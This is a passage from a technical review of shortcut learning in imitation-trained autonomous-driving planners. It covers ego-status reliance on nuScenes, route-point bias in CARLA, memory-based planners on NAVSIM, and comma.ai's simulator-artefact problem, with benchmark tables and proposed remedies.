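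Older policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, had ratios above one, meaning that their actions depended more on the previous action than the expert's did. The diffusion policies' actions depended less on it, with ratios roughly 10 to 100 times too low, although these policies received 16 time steps of history. Part of this could come from the random numbers used to generate the actions, which make successive actions vary even when the situation hardly changes.

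In Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks, a longer history unexpectedly hurt the diffusion policies clearly, but not the older ones, which copied more. Excessive predictability is therefore not a reliable sign that history is hurting performance.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, reverses the aim of the 2020 adversary. The policy has to output the past actions along with the future ones,

$$\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t}),$$

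so its features have to retain what the robot has already done. On four real tasks that require memory, such as transferring exactly two scoops, policies trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without history averaged 15%, and those with history but without past-token prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute part of this explanation. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies with different history lengths, network designs and amounts of data. A longer history did no harm in one simple lifting task, even with little data. In two harder tasks it lowered the success rate when data were scarce, but the gap shrank as they added demonstrations. The network design that Torne and colleagues had used often failed with long histories,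 while another design did much better. Agarwal and colleagues' ordinary policies all predicted past actions, yet some still failed. They also found that fixing the image-processing layers in advance, which Torne and colleagues had treated as a way to save computing time, contributed to the success.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that long-history policies overfit when data are scarce and then drift into unfamiliar situations when they act. To counter this, they vary the length of the history during training, somewhat as ChauffeurNet sometimes erased the past positions. With little data, this improved success rates by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task. More data also helped, which is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' view that limited data are part of the problem. But Agarwal and colleagues write that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion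 policies. The mix of steady and changing actions also differs between a robot arm pushing a block and a car in traffic, so neither study establishes how much history a driving network can use safely.

Driving researchers still feed networks several frames at a time. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a network that receives five successive sets of camera, laser, vehicle and lane data, which together cover a quarter of a second.

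*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a closed-loop test for copying in planners, which receive a map and the positions of road users instead of images. Because a recorded driver's future path depends strongly on the past one, the benchmark keeps the first second of a real drive from Waymo's recordings and changes the destination. A search through the lane map finds new destinations, about as far away as the original, that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. A planner that only extends the car's past motion would drive much the same way whatever the destination, so it should fail when the new one requires a turn.

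This separates the car's past motion from the correct future action, which ordinary recordings rarely do. But a planner could also fail because the new manoeuvre was rare in its training data. Zhou and colleagues give an example of this, in which most recorded drivers at a junction go straight and the planner produces an unreasonable path when going straight isn't an option. To show that a planner is copying its past motion, a test would also have to vary that motion while keeping the destination fixed.

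## Planners that lean on the car's own speed and past motion

A network that copies its previous action usually has to infer that action from successive images. Many newer planners instead receive the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn directly as numbers. Researchers call these readings the ego status, and some include the navigation command. By 2023, planners with these inputs had the best scores on a popular open-loop test, and two research groups examined how much the cameras contributed to those scores.

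### How nuScenes scores a plan

nuScenes is a collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. For each recorded moment, a planner outputs the car's positions over the next three seconds, half a second apart. The distance score, usually called the L2 error, is the average gap between these positions and the ones the human driver reached:

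$$L2(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert, \qquad n = \frac{T}{0.5\ \text{s}},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is a planned position, $p_i$ the recorded one and $T$ a horizon of one, two or three seconds. Papers usually report all three horizons and their average.

The collision score places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether the box overlaps a vehicle or pedestrian in the recording. Those vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

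Most driving in nuScenes is steady, which favours planners that extend the car's current motion. A planner that always assumes the car will hold its speed would miss the start of every stop. If the driver starts braking at 2 metres per second squared, the planned position is 9 metres too far ahead after three seconds, and the average error over the six planned positions is 3.8 metres. But if this happens in one frame in ten, and the car holds its speed in the other nine, the overall error is only 0.38 metres, which would be a good score.

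The collision score also has problems. The usual code divides the ground into squares and marks the occupied ones. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that with half-metre squares, about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable either. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), UniAD's official code calculates both scores differently from VAD's.

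### A planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues at Baidu built a planner called AD-MLP whose only input is 21 numbers. It receives no images, map or information about other vehicles. Twelve of the numbers give the car's position and heading in four past frames, three give its velocity and rate of turn, three give the corresponding accelerations, and three encode the navigation command (left, straight or right). A small three-layer network uses these to predict the car's next six positions and headings.

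The researchers added the inputs one at a time and compared the results with published scores for camera-based planners.

| Planner | Average distance | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP, past positions only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| With acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| With acceleration and velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| With navigation command as well | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
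| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.31% |

The full version came closer to the human path than VAD did. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate, but Zhai and colleagues calculate that a gap of this size comes from only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

The navigation command makes the task easier than it would be on the road, because the code derives it from the recorded future. If the driver moves more than two metres left within the next three seconds, the command is "left". Deriving the command this way is common practice, and UniAD and VAD received it too. Even without the command, AD-MLP's distance was slightly lower than VAD's.

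AD-MLP shows that ego status is enough to score well on nuScenes, but it doesn't show that VAD or UniAD rely on it. Zhai and colleagues were interested in the benchmark, and called their own network an "impractical toy" that could not drive.

AD-MLP also performed poorly in later closed-loop tests. Huang and colleagues list its driving score on Bench2Drive as 18.05, with no routes completed successfully. It also has by far the largest distance error on that benchmark's recordings, at 3.64 metres, compared with 0.73 for UniAD. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark based on real traffic, it has a success rate of 1% and again the largest distance error of the planners tested. The shortcut that works on nuScenes therefore fails on more varied recordings, even in open-loop tests. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop tests can still be informative if the scenes are difficult enough.

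### Testing which inputs VAD uses

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past positions, because they thought that positions produced by a human driver might leak the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading angle and navigation command.

They also scored all planners with the same code, which used a finer grid and rotated the car's box to follow the planned path. This code gave the released version of UniAD an average distance of 0.66 metres, rather than the 1.03 in the earlier comparison. A third score measured how often a plan crossed the edge of the road.

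| Planner | Where it receives ego status | Distance | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | Only input | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Only input | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Scene features and planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Scene features only | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
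| VAD | Scene features and planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Without ego status, both camera planners were further from the human path than a rule that drives straight ahead at the current speed. They matched Ego-MLP in collisions and came close to it in distance from the human path only when their planning layers received ego status too.

The table also shows that ego status can enter a network where researchers overlook it. UniAD and VAD both use BEVFormer, a module that combines camera images and the car's motion into a top-down grid of features. Removing the motion data from BEVFormer barely affected object detection, but it raised VAD's distance error from 0.72 to 1.25 metres. A planner would therefore still receive ego status if researchers removed it only from the planning layers.

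Li and colleagues tested what VAD relied on by altering one input at a time in the released version with ego status in its planner. They also blanked the images given to a version without ego status.

| VAD version and altered input | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| With ego status, nothing altered | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| With ego status, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| With ego status, speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% |
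| With ego status, speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| With ego status, speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% |
| Without ego status, nothing altered | 1.25 m | 1.09% |
| Without ego status, blank images | 4.33 m | 7.63% |

With blank images, the version of VAD that receives ego status could no longer detect any objects, yet its plans moved only slightly further from the human path. This test removes an input from a trained planner, so unlike the score of a blind model, it is evidence of what the planner uses. The version without ego status planned much worse with blank images, which shows that VAD's design can extract useful information from images, but the version with ego status used them far less.

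The planner still made some use of its camera images. At the three-second horizon, blanking them raised the collision rate from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 test samples. Because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, a planner could have a good average without its cameras even if it depended heavily on them in difficult scenes.

Halving the reported speed and increasing it by half produce nearly the same error, each about half the error for a speed of zero, as one would expect if the length of VAD's plan were roughly proportional to the reported speed. But it is sensible for a planner to use the speedometer. Given a false reading of zero, a sound planner might also plan a path that starts from rest, and the score would count this as an error. The speed test shows that VAD follows the reported speed over any sign of motion in the images, but the blank-image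 test is better evidence that it makes little use of what the images show of the road.

### How the scores reward driving straight

The scores used to judge planners are part of the problem. Li and colleagues also tested a simple camera planner without ego status, before and after training it to detect map elements such as lane boundaries. With this training, its average distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.59 to 0.89%. But its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78%, and its plans crossed the road edge less often over all scenes. Because turns make up only about 13% of the test samples, the average error and overall collision rate rose even though turning became safer.

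UniAD has an optional final step that pushes the planned path away from other vehicles. It lowered the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51%, while road-edge crossings rose from 1.72 to 7.83%. The usual collision score improves because it doesn't include road-edge crossings.

The road-edge score can mislead in the same way. When Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of the VAD version without ego status, its rate of crossing the road edge roughly doubled in turns, from 9.1 to 17.6%, but its overall rate stayed at 3.8%. The blind planner tended to go straight, which rarely takes a car off a straight road.

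None of these tests let VAD drive, so they leave open whether ego status made it a worse driver.

### Ego state and driving on nuPlan

nuPlan provides 1,300 hours of recorded driving from four cities and a simulator in which a planner drives for 15 seconds from a recorded starting point. The planners receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of images. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to traffic through a simple car-following rule.

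Here too, the planner with the best open-loop score was not the best driver. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, compares a network that imitates human paths with a planner that uses the same kind of car-following rule. The network scored higher than the rule-based planner in open-loop testing, 0.52 against 0.30, but lower in replayed traffic, 0.47 against 0.73.

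In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng and colleagues trained versions of one nuPlan planner with different information about the car's own motion. The simplest version received only the car's current position and heading. The results below are for randomly selected scenes, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Information about the car itself | Open-loop score | Driving score, replayed traffic | Driving score, reactive traffic |
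|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| With speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| With speed and acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| With speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |

Giving the planner past motion produced the best open-loop score and by far the worst driving. The current readings had a similar but smaller effect. Each added reading improved the open-loop score, but every version with them drove worse than the one that received only position and heading. In harder scenes with reactive traffic, the driving score fell from 63.1 with position and heading to 56.0 with all the readings, although in replayed traffic most versions scored about the same.

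Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. In another comparison in the same paper, the version with all the readings and no dropout has a driving score of 74.8 in reactive traffic instead of 77.5. The drop of about 25 points in replayed traffic with past motion is much larger than this 2.7-point difference, but some of the drops with current readings are not.

The harm from the current readings also depended on how the researchers trained the planner. For the versions in the table, they randomly shifted the car's starting state during training and redrew the scene around its new position, so that the planner practised recovering from mistakes. Without this practice, the version with speed and acceleration drove better in replayed traffic, scoring 80.7 against 71.9 for the version with only position and heading. Practice raised the simpler planner's score by 14 points and the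 other's by only one.

Cheng and colleagues think practice at recovering helped so little because that planner's main problem was that it extended its current motion. If drifting into unfamiliar positions were the whole problem, the practice should have helped both planners, so the result is useful evidence in the dispute over distribution shift. It fits the shortcut explanation, but it also means that removing the car's speed as an input is not enough on its own.

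### Dropping one reading at a time

The remedy by Cheng and colleagues keeps all the readings and withholds some of them during training, much as ChauffeurNet withheld its trail of past positions. It works in three steps:

1. A small layer turns each reading, such as speed or steering angle, into its own vector.
2. For each training example, the method drops each of these vectors with a set probability, except those for position and heading.
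3. An attention layer combines the remaining vectors into one description of the car's state.

The final planner used a dropout probability of 75%. If speed, acceleration and steering angle are dropped independently, all three are missing in about 42% of the training examples. The network receives every reading when it drives.

With dropout, the driving score of the planner given all the readings rose from 83.2 to 86.5 in replayed traffic and from 74.8 to 80.6 in reactive traffic, but its open-loop score fell from 88.6 to 87.1. The ChauffeurNet paper had no comparison with and without dropout.

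Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the planner used the steering angle. In one recorded left turn, they changed the reported angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees) without changing the rest of the scene. The ordinary planner's path then left the road, while the path of the planner trained with dropout changed less. The test is direct, but the paper illustrates it with only one scene.

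### Separate scene and motion branches

Two later methods modify VAD, and their developers tested both by altering the reported speed. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame VAD's design, which mixes ego status with the camera features before planning begins. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from scene features built without ego status and another that receives ego status and makes a second plan. A final module combines the internal features behind the two plans, taking the scene into account.

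The two branches aren't completely separate. Scene features built without the car's motion tend to blur moving objects, so during training the scene branch also learns to match the other branch's features. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak ego status back into the scene branch, but argue that the leak is negligible because the matching concentrates on the areas around other road users.

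Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use a standard correction from causal inference. One of their examples is a recording in which other vehicles brake mostly at junctions. A planner might then learn to slow down at every junction, including empty ones. The correction averages over the possible contexts $z$:

$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, z)\,P(z),$$

where $S$ is the scene and $Y$ the output. Each context counts according to how common it is in the recordings as a whole, instead of how often it occurs with that particular scene.

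The contexts have no labels, so CausalVAD estimates them. A trained VAD processes all the recordings, and a clustering program sorts its internal features into 10 typical patterns for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the motion of other vehicles. A new network then learns to subtract the part of each feature that it can predict from these patterns. The patterns may not correspond to real confounders, and none of the three problems the method targets involves ego status.

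Both papers report the distance error on nuScenes after altering the speed, alongside results for their own retrained copies of VAD. VAD-Tiny is a smaller version of VAD.

| Planner | Correct speed | Speed set to zero | Speed halved | Speed increased by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 3.05 m | 3.22 m |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 m | 4.08 m | 2.41 m | 2.74 m |
| VAD-Tiny | 0.74 m | 6.94 m | 3.80 m | 4.08 m |
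| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 4.80 m | 2.84 m | 3.26 m |

When the reported speed was set to zero, every planner's error grew about ninefold. Measured in metres, which is a fairer way to show how far the plans moved, the error grew 27% less for AdaptiveAD than for VAD, and 31% less for CausalVAD than for VAD-Tiny. Both methods seem to have reduced the dependence on reported speed without coming close to removing it. As with the original VAD test, some of that dependence is appropriate.

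AdaptiveAD's developers repeated the test in closed loop on Bench2Drive.

| Reported speed | VAD: driving score | VAD: successful routes | AdaptiveAD: driving score | AdaptiveAD: successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.4 | 16.9% | 49.5 | 19.2% |
| Set to zero | 14.6 | 3.5% | 19.9 | 5.8% |
| Halved | 41.2 | 13.2% | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Increased by half | 22.8 | 7.3% | 29.9 | 9.5% |

Halving the reported speed did surprisingly little damage. If a plan's length were proportional to the reported speed, the car would slow down with every new plan and soon stop. VAD probably based its target speed partly on something else in these tests, so the nearly proportional relationship between reported speed and plan length on nuScenes may not hold when it drives on Bench2Drive.

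AdaptiveAD kept a larger share of its score than VAD when the speed input was zero or too high, and about the same share when it was halved. These figures measure how much a faulty speedometer degrades a planner's driving. A shortcut can cause errors even when the speedometer is right, so the results with the correct speed are more relevant to the suspected danger. AdaptiveAD scored five points higher than VAD with the correct speed, but its additional training tasks and new attention layer may explain some of that gap, and the paper tests their separate effects only in open loop.

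CausalVAD also scored 49.8 in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, compared with 42.7 for VAD-Tiny. The speed was altered only in the open-loop test, so we don't know whether the better driving has anything to do with ego status.

### Training on lanes instead of the driver's exact path

Huang and colleagues trace causal confusion to the recorded paths themselves. A driver may stray from the middle of a lane out of habit or because of the weather, and a network that has to reproduce such deviations will look for something in its input that predicts them. Their method, perception-guided self-supervision, changes what the network learns to output in three ways:

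- Where the recorded path runs close to the centre line of the driver's target lane, points on that line replace the driver's positions as the training target.
- The network learns to choose between the current lane and its neighbours. The correct answer is the lane in which the driver ended up.
- A penalty applies when the planned path overlaps the predicted path of another road user.

On Bench2Drive, this planner had a driving score of 78.1 and completed 48.6% of the routes successfully, compared with 42.4 and 15.0% for VAD. Huang and colleagues also tested merging and overtaking while adding the planner's parts one at a time. The average success rate in these two tasks was 14.9% with imitation alone, 25.4% with the centre lines, 34.1% with lane choice added and 54.2% with all three.

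Another version used the new training signals without any imitation loss. It succeeded in 33.4% of trials, more than twice as many as the version trained by imitation alone, even though its average distance from the recorded path was more than three times as large (2.89 metres compared with 0.87).

The closed-loop results are strong, but the experiments never change or remove the ego status, so they don't measure how much the planner relies on it. Better lane-keeping and collision avoidance could explain the gains even if the planner uses the car's speed exactly as before.

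### Vision-language models

Some recent planners build on vision-language models, which process images and text together and can describe their decisions in words. As with VAD, their nuScenes scores don't show whether they rely on the cameras or on the car's own motion. *CausalVAD* lists one of these planners, ORION, with an average distance of 0.34 metres and a collision rate of 0.37%. Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras, scored 0.35 metres and 0.37% in tests by Li and colleagues. The two papers may calculate the scores slightly differently, and ORION could have reached its result by using its camera images. Blanking those images or changing the car's reported speed could help show which inputs ORION relies on, but the speed test in *CausalVAD* covers only CausalVAD and VAD-Tiny.

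A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. Tang and colleagues describe a scene in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car. Senna, another vision-language planner, responded safely but attributed its manoeuvre to a nonexistent problem, low clearance under an overpass.

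## Cues supplied by the test setup

Any real car could measure its own speed and past motion, but other cues exist only because of how engineers train or test a network. For example, a simulator may supply route points that lie exactly on the lane centre, or camera images with traces of the software that altered them. A closed-loop test, in which the network drives, doesn't necessarily expose its reliance on such a cue, because the simulator still supplies the cue.

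### Steering towards the next route point

A network that drives in CARLA needs route information. Many newer networks receive the position of the next route point relative to the car, rather than a navigation command. The points are about 30 metres apart on average and lie in the centre of the lane.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examined these networks because they followed their routes better than expected. The networks had not been trained to recover from mistakes, so small steering errors should have added up over routes of about 1.5 kilometres, but the cars completed most of the distance.

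To find out whether the route points explained this, Jaeger and colleagues trained TransFuser once with points and once with commands, and tested both versions in towns withheld from training. With points, the cars completed 84% of their routes on average and never took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from the lane. With commands, they completed 56% and went off the route 0.86 times per kilometre. Adding training images from a second, randomly shifted camera didn't help the version with commands, which then completed 54%.

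This comparison shows that the points help, but not how, because a point also gives more detail about where to turn than a command does. The researchers therefore forced cars out of their lanes and looked at the paths the networks planned. In the scenes they show, TransFuser and another network, LAV, planned paths that bent towards the nearest route point. The expert's path in the recordings always runs through the points, so steering towards the next one is a good way to imitate the expert.

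Suppose a car has drifted one metre to the right on a straight road, and the next point is ten metres ahead. Steering towards the point brings the car back to the lane centre, even if the network never learned to recover. Now suppose the lane runs straight for 15 metres and then turns left at a right angle, and the next point is 15 metres past the corner. A car that heads directly for this point cuts the corner and strays up to 7.5 metres from the lane centre.

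TransFuser and a third network, TCP, made this kind of mistake at night in an unfamiliar town and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser also outputs a top-down map of the road, which was quite accurate in that scene. Its internal features therefore contained the shape of the road, but its planned path followed the route point.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step in which TransFuser averages its grid of scene features into a single list of numbers, which discards much of the information about location. When they replaced the averaging with attention layers that keep the positions, route completion rose from 84 to 93%, and collisions with poles and other fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training images from the shifted camera lowered the collision rate further, to 0.10. These gains are consistent with the network relying less on the route points, but better use of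 the scene could also prevent collisions by itself. Moving a route point sideways without changing the camera view would have measured the reliance directly.

This shortcut improved the driving overall, unlike most of the cues in earlier sections, but it works only if the points are accurate. If a map error or poor satellite positioning shifts a point one metre to the side, a car steering towards it ends up one metre off centre. CARLA's points are exact in both training and tests, so high route completion there doesn't show that a network can find the lane centre from its sensors.

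### Route points in later CARLA models

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in TransFuser++, Jaeger and colleagues' improved network. When the next point lay in a neighbouring lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of surrounding traffic and obstacles. When the point was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke down completely. Both failures also occurred in clear weather and light traffic, so poor perception was an unlikely cause.

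Nguyen and colleagues blame the way the network received the point. It entered through a small module at the very end, after the layers that process the scene. There it strongly influenced the path but could hardly be combined with information about the road. Another part of the network set the target speed without using the point, so the speed didn't suit the steering once the car had left its route. A single point also gives too little information about manoeuvres such as lane changes.

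They removed the final module and fed the point in alongside the scene features. They then gave the network the previous, current and next points, and made it switch to the next point earlier. The table shows driving scores averaged over three trained networks, on 36 routes of about two kilometres and on Bench2Drive's short routes.

| How the network receives route points | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
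|---|---|---|
| One point, through the final module | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| One point, alongside the scene features | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three points, alongside the scene features | 42.1 | 89.3 |

On the longer routes, the gain from using three points instead of one was smaller than the variation between training runs that used one. Changing where the point entered the network made more difference, mainly because the planned path broke down less often.

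The changes also made the cars leave their routes more often, because they no longer steered sharply back towards the points after a mistake. That steering had compensated for a weakness in recovery that the new design didn't fix.

The position of the points can also differ between training and testing. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's test software placed the points roughly ten times as far ahead of UniAD and VAD as the training data did, and that reducing this mismatch raised both models' driving scores by more than six.

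### Driving from memories of a location

Blind planners could score well on nuScenes by using the car's own motion. To try to prevent this, NAVSIM removed scenes that a car could handle at constant speed and replaced the distance score with a composite one.

In the first version, NAVSIM v1, the software simulates the car on the planned four-second path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The composite score for each scene is

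$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{w_1\,\text{TTC} + w_2\,\text{EP} + w_3\,\text{C}}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3},$$

where NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. The weighted average covers time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a path that leaves the road scores badly however much progress it makes. The planner never receives a new image during the four seconds and can't revise its plan.

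Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how well a planner can score without any view of the current traffic. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of Lübeck, modified DrivoR, a planner that turns the images from several cameras into 64 sets of features, proposes a number of paths and picks the one it rates highest. Their version, MemoryDrivoR, works as follows:

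1. DrivoR's image network processes the training drives. The software stores the resulting features together with the car's position and heading at the time.
2. In a test, the software looks up the car's position and retrieves up to ten stored views from within 20 metres, each from a different drive.
3. It calculates where each stored view lies relative to the car. If $T_m$ describes the position and heading of the old view and $T_t$ those of the car now, the relative position is $T_t^{-1}T_m$.
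4. A small network compresses each view from 64 sets of features to eight, and the planner uses these in place of features from the current cameras.

The planner also receives the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command. Most of the stored views come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show the road layout, a pedestrian crossing or a place that is usually crowded, but not where a pedestrian is now or what colour a traffic light is.

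Löwens and colleagues compared this planner with the original DrivoR, a version of DrivoR without cameras or memory, and a simple network that received only ego status.

| Planner on NAVSIM v1 | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR with cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| MemoryDrivoR | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with neither | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
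| Simple ego-status network | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |

DrivoR lost 20.8 points without cameras, and memory restored 18.2 of them. A single stored view was enough for a score of 89.8. Replacing the memories with a detailed map gave a lower score of 86.6, perhaps because stored images also contain information that maps leave out, such as how busy a place tends to be.

The planner had few collisions even though it had no view of the traffic. Löwens and colleagues found that it drove more cautiously than DrivoR, especially where dense traffic was likely, and a slow car meets few other road users in four seconds. The benchmark also helped by starting each scene with the human driver's recorded speed and acceleration. In most of the scenes the researchers examined where the planner stopped at a red light or a crossing, the human driver had already begun to brake. The ego status included this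 braking, and the planner's memory of a crossing ahead was a further cue to continue it.

NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage with artificial images showing the view from slightly different starting points, and its traffic reacts to the car. But each new starting point again comes with a sensible speed, and the memory planner still scored nearly as well as the planner with cameras.

### Where driving from memory fails

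The researchers ran the same comparison on closed-loop driving benchmarks. The scores in the table are on different scales, so only those within a row are comparable.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
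| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

RealEngine, a simulator built from real recordings, provides the clearest contrast between open-loop and closed-loop tests, running both on the same 14 NAVSIM scenes for the same short duration. In open loop, a planner relying on memory did as well as one using cameras, but in closed loop it scored almost 16 points lower. After the first closed-loop step, the ego status reflects the planner's own driving and no longer shows what the human driver was doing.

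When the simulator added road users who weren't in the original recordings, the memory planner did worse than the planner with neither cameras nor memory. Its memory of the road may have led it to drive on into traffic it couldn't detect, although there were only 21 of these tests.

On Bench2Drive, the memory planner completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Each route starts with the car standing still, so the starting speed provides no cue. Driving scores from memory and with cameras differed most where the car had to respond to other road users. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, the score was 28.2 from memory and 64.5 with cameras. But the planner completed all five routes in which another car merges from a motorway slip road, because it had learned to slow down before these merges.

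Unlike the other closed-loop tests, HUGSIM shows only a small gap between driving with cameras and driving from memory, even though its trips can last almost a minute. Its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. A closed-loop test therefore doesn't measure how well a planner reacts to traffic unless the traffic requires a reaction.

### Did the planners memorise the test locations?

The training and test drives in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive overlap in location, so a camera planner could also have learned facts about particular places. Löwens and colleagues tested this by retraining the ordinary camera-based DrivoR on data that excluded some of the test locations.

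DrivoR's NAVSIM v2 score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when it was trained without the Pittsburgh drives. Its Bench2Drive score in two of CARLA's towns stayed about the same when it was trained without those towns (61.0 with them and 61.2 without). Memorised locations are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's scores.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, got a different result with a CARLA planner that receives a road map and a list of objects instead of images. They tested it on 20 long routes in one town. Leaving this town out of the training data lowered its score from 28.6 to 13.4. They also list a drop from 4.9 to 2.1 for TransFuser++, which uses cameras.

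These drops could reflect less varied training data rather than memorisation of the town. Almost 40% of the original training data came from the town, and Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it by repeating examples from elsewhere. The Bosch study removed only about 20% of the training data, and its Bench2Drive routes are far shorter, about 150 metres compared with 12.4 kilometres, which leaves less time for errors to accumulate. Whether a planner depends on familiar locations probably varies with the planner, the training data and the test.

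The memory experiment can't show whether DrivoR reacts to other road users, because MemoryDrivoR is a separately trained planner. Its score, like AD-MLP's on nuScenes, shows what is enough to do well on the benchmark, but the ordinary DrivoR may still earn its score by responding to traffic. Löwens and colleagues therefore present their result as a warning about the benchmark. Testing DrivoR itself would require changing the traffic in its camera images and checking whether its path changed.

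### Rendering errors in comma.ai's training simulator

comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance devices for ordinary cars, ran into a cue that its own training software had created. Its early cloned networks predicted human paths well but let the car drift out of its lane, because the recordings contained few examples of how to correct a small error.

To create such examples, the engineers built a simulator from recorded videos. It warped each image so that the car appeared to have moved sideways, and the network learned to plan a path back to where the human had driven.

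The warping revealed the correct path. If the software moves the car half a metre to the right, the correct path leads half a metre back to the left, and the image contains distortions that correspond to exactly this shift. A network can therefore measure the distortion and ignore the road. When the simulated car is on the human's path, the image has no distortion, so the network learns that an undistorted image means the car is on course.

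A real camera never produces these distortions, so in a real car the network always predicted that it was on course and never corrected its drift. The same network drove well in the simulator because the closed-loop test warped the images just as the training had, so the fault appeared only when the network drove with unaltered images.

Jaeger and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained networks with shifted views, because CARLA can render a correct image from any camera position. Software that starts from recorded video has to estimate what a shifted camera would have recorded.

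The engineers' solution was to remove information about the warping before the network learned to recover:

1. They trained the image-processing layers on unaltered videos to predict the human path.
2. During this training, they penalised the amount of information in the features, much as Wen and colleagues did in their adversarial method. Information about warping is useless for unaltered videos, so the penalty favours features that leave it out.
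3. They fixed these layers and trained only the remaining ones in the simulator.

The penalty was necessary because comma.ai had found in tests that ordinary features still contained information about the warping. With the penalty, the network drove well in the simulator and on the road. This is good evidence that the distortions had caused the failure, although the company described it as an engineering problem and didn't publish failure rates with and without the penalty. Harald Schäfer, the company's head of autonomy, writes in *Autonomy* that this kind of steering came out as an option in March 2021 and became the default in July 2022.

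A later simulator estimated the distance to each part of the scene and redrew the image from the simulated car's position, but this still left errors. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that some of these errors correlate with how far the simulated car has moved from the recorded position, and that the network exploits this correlation. A companion post by comma.ai, with the same title, lists sources of error including wrong distances, invented detail in areas the camera hadn't seen, and reflections at night. To limit the errors, the engineers usually kept the simulated car within four metres of its recorded position.

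The company's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026) explain why the problem held back its driving software. Engineers could improve the simulator by hand or restrict the information in the network's features, but any improvement to the network risked making it better at exploiting the simulator's errors. The new release therefore uses a network trained entirely in a world model, a much larger network that learns from recorded drives and generates the video frames itself.

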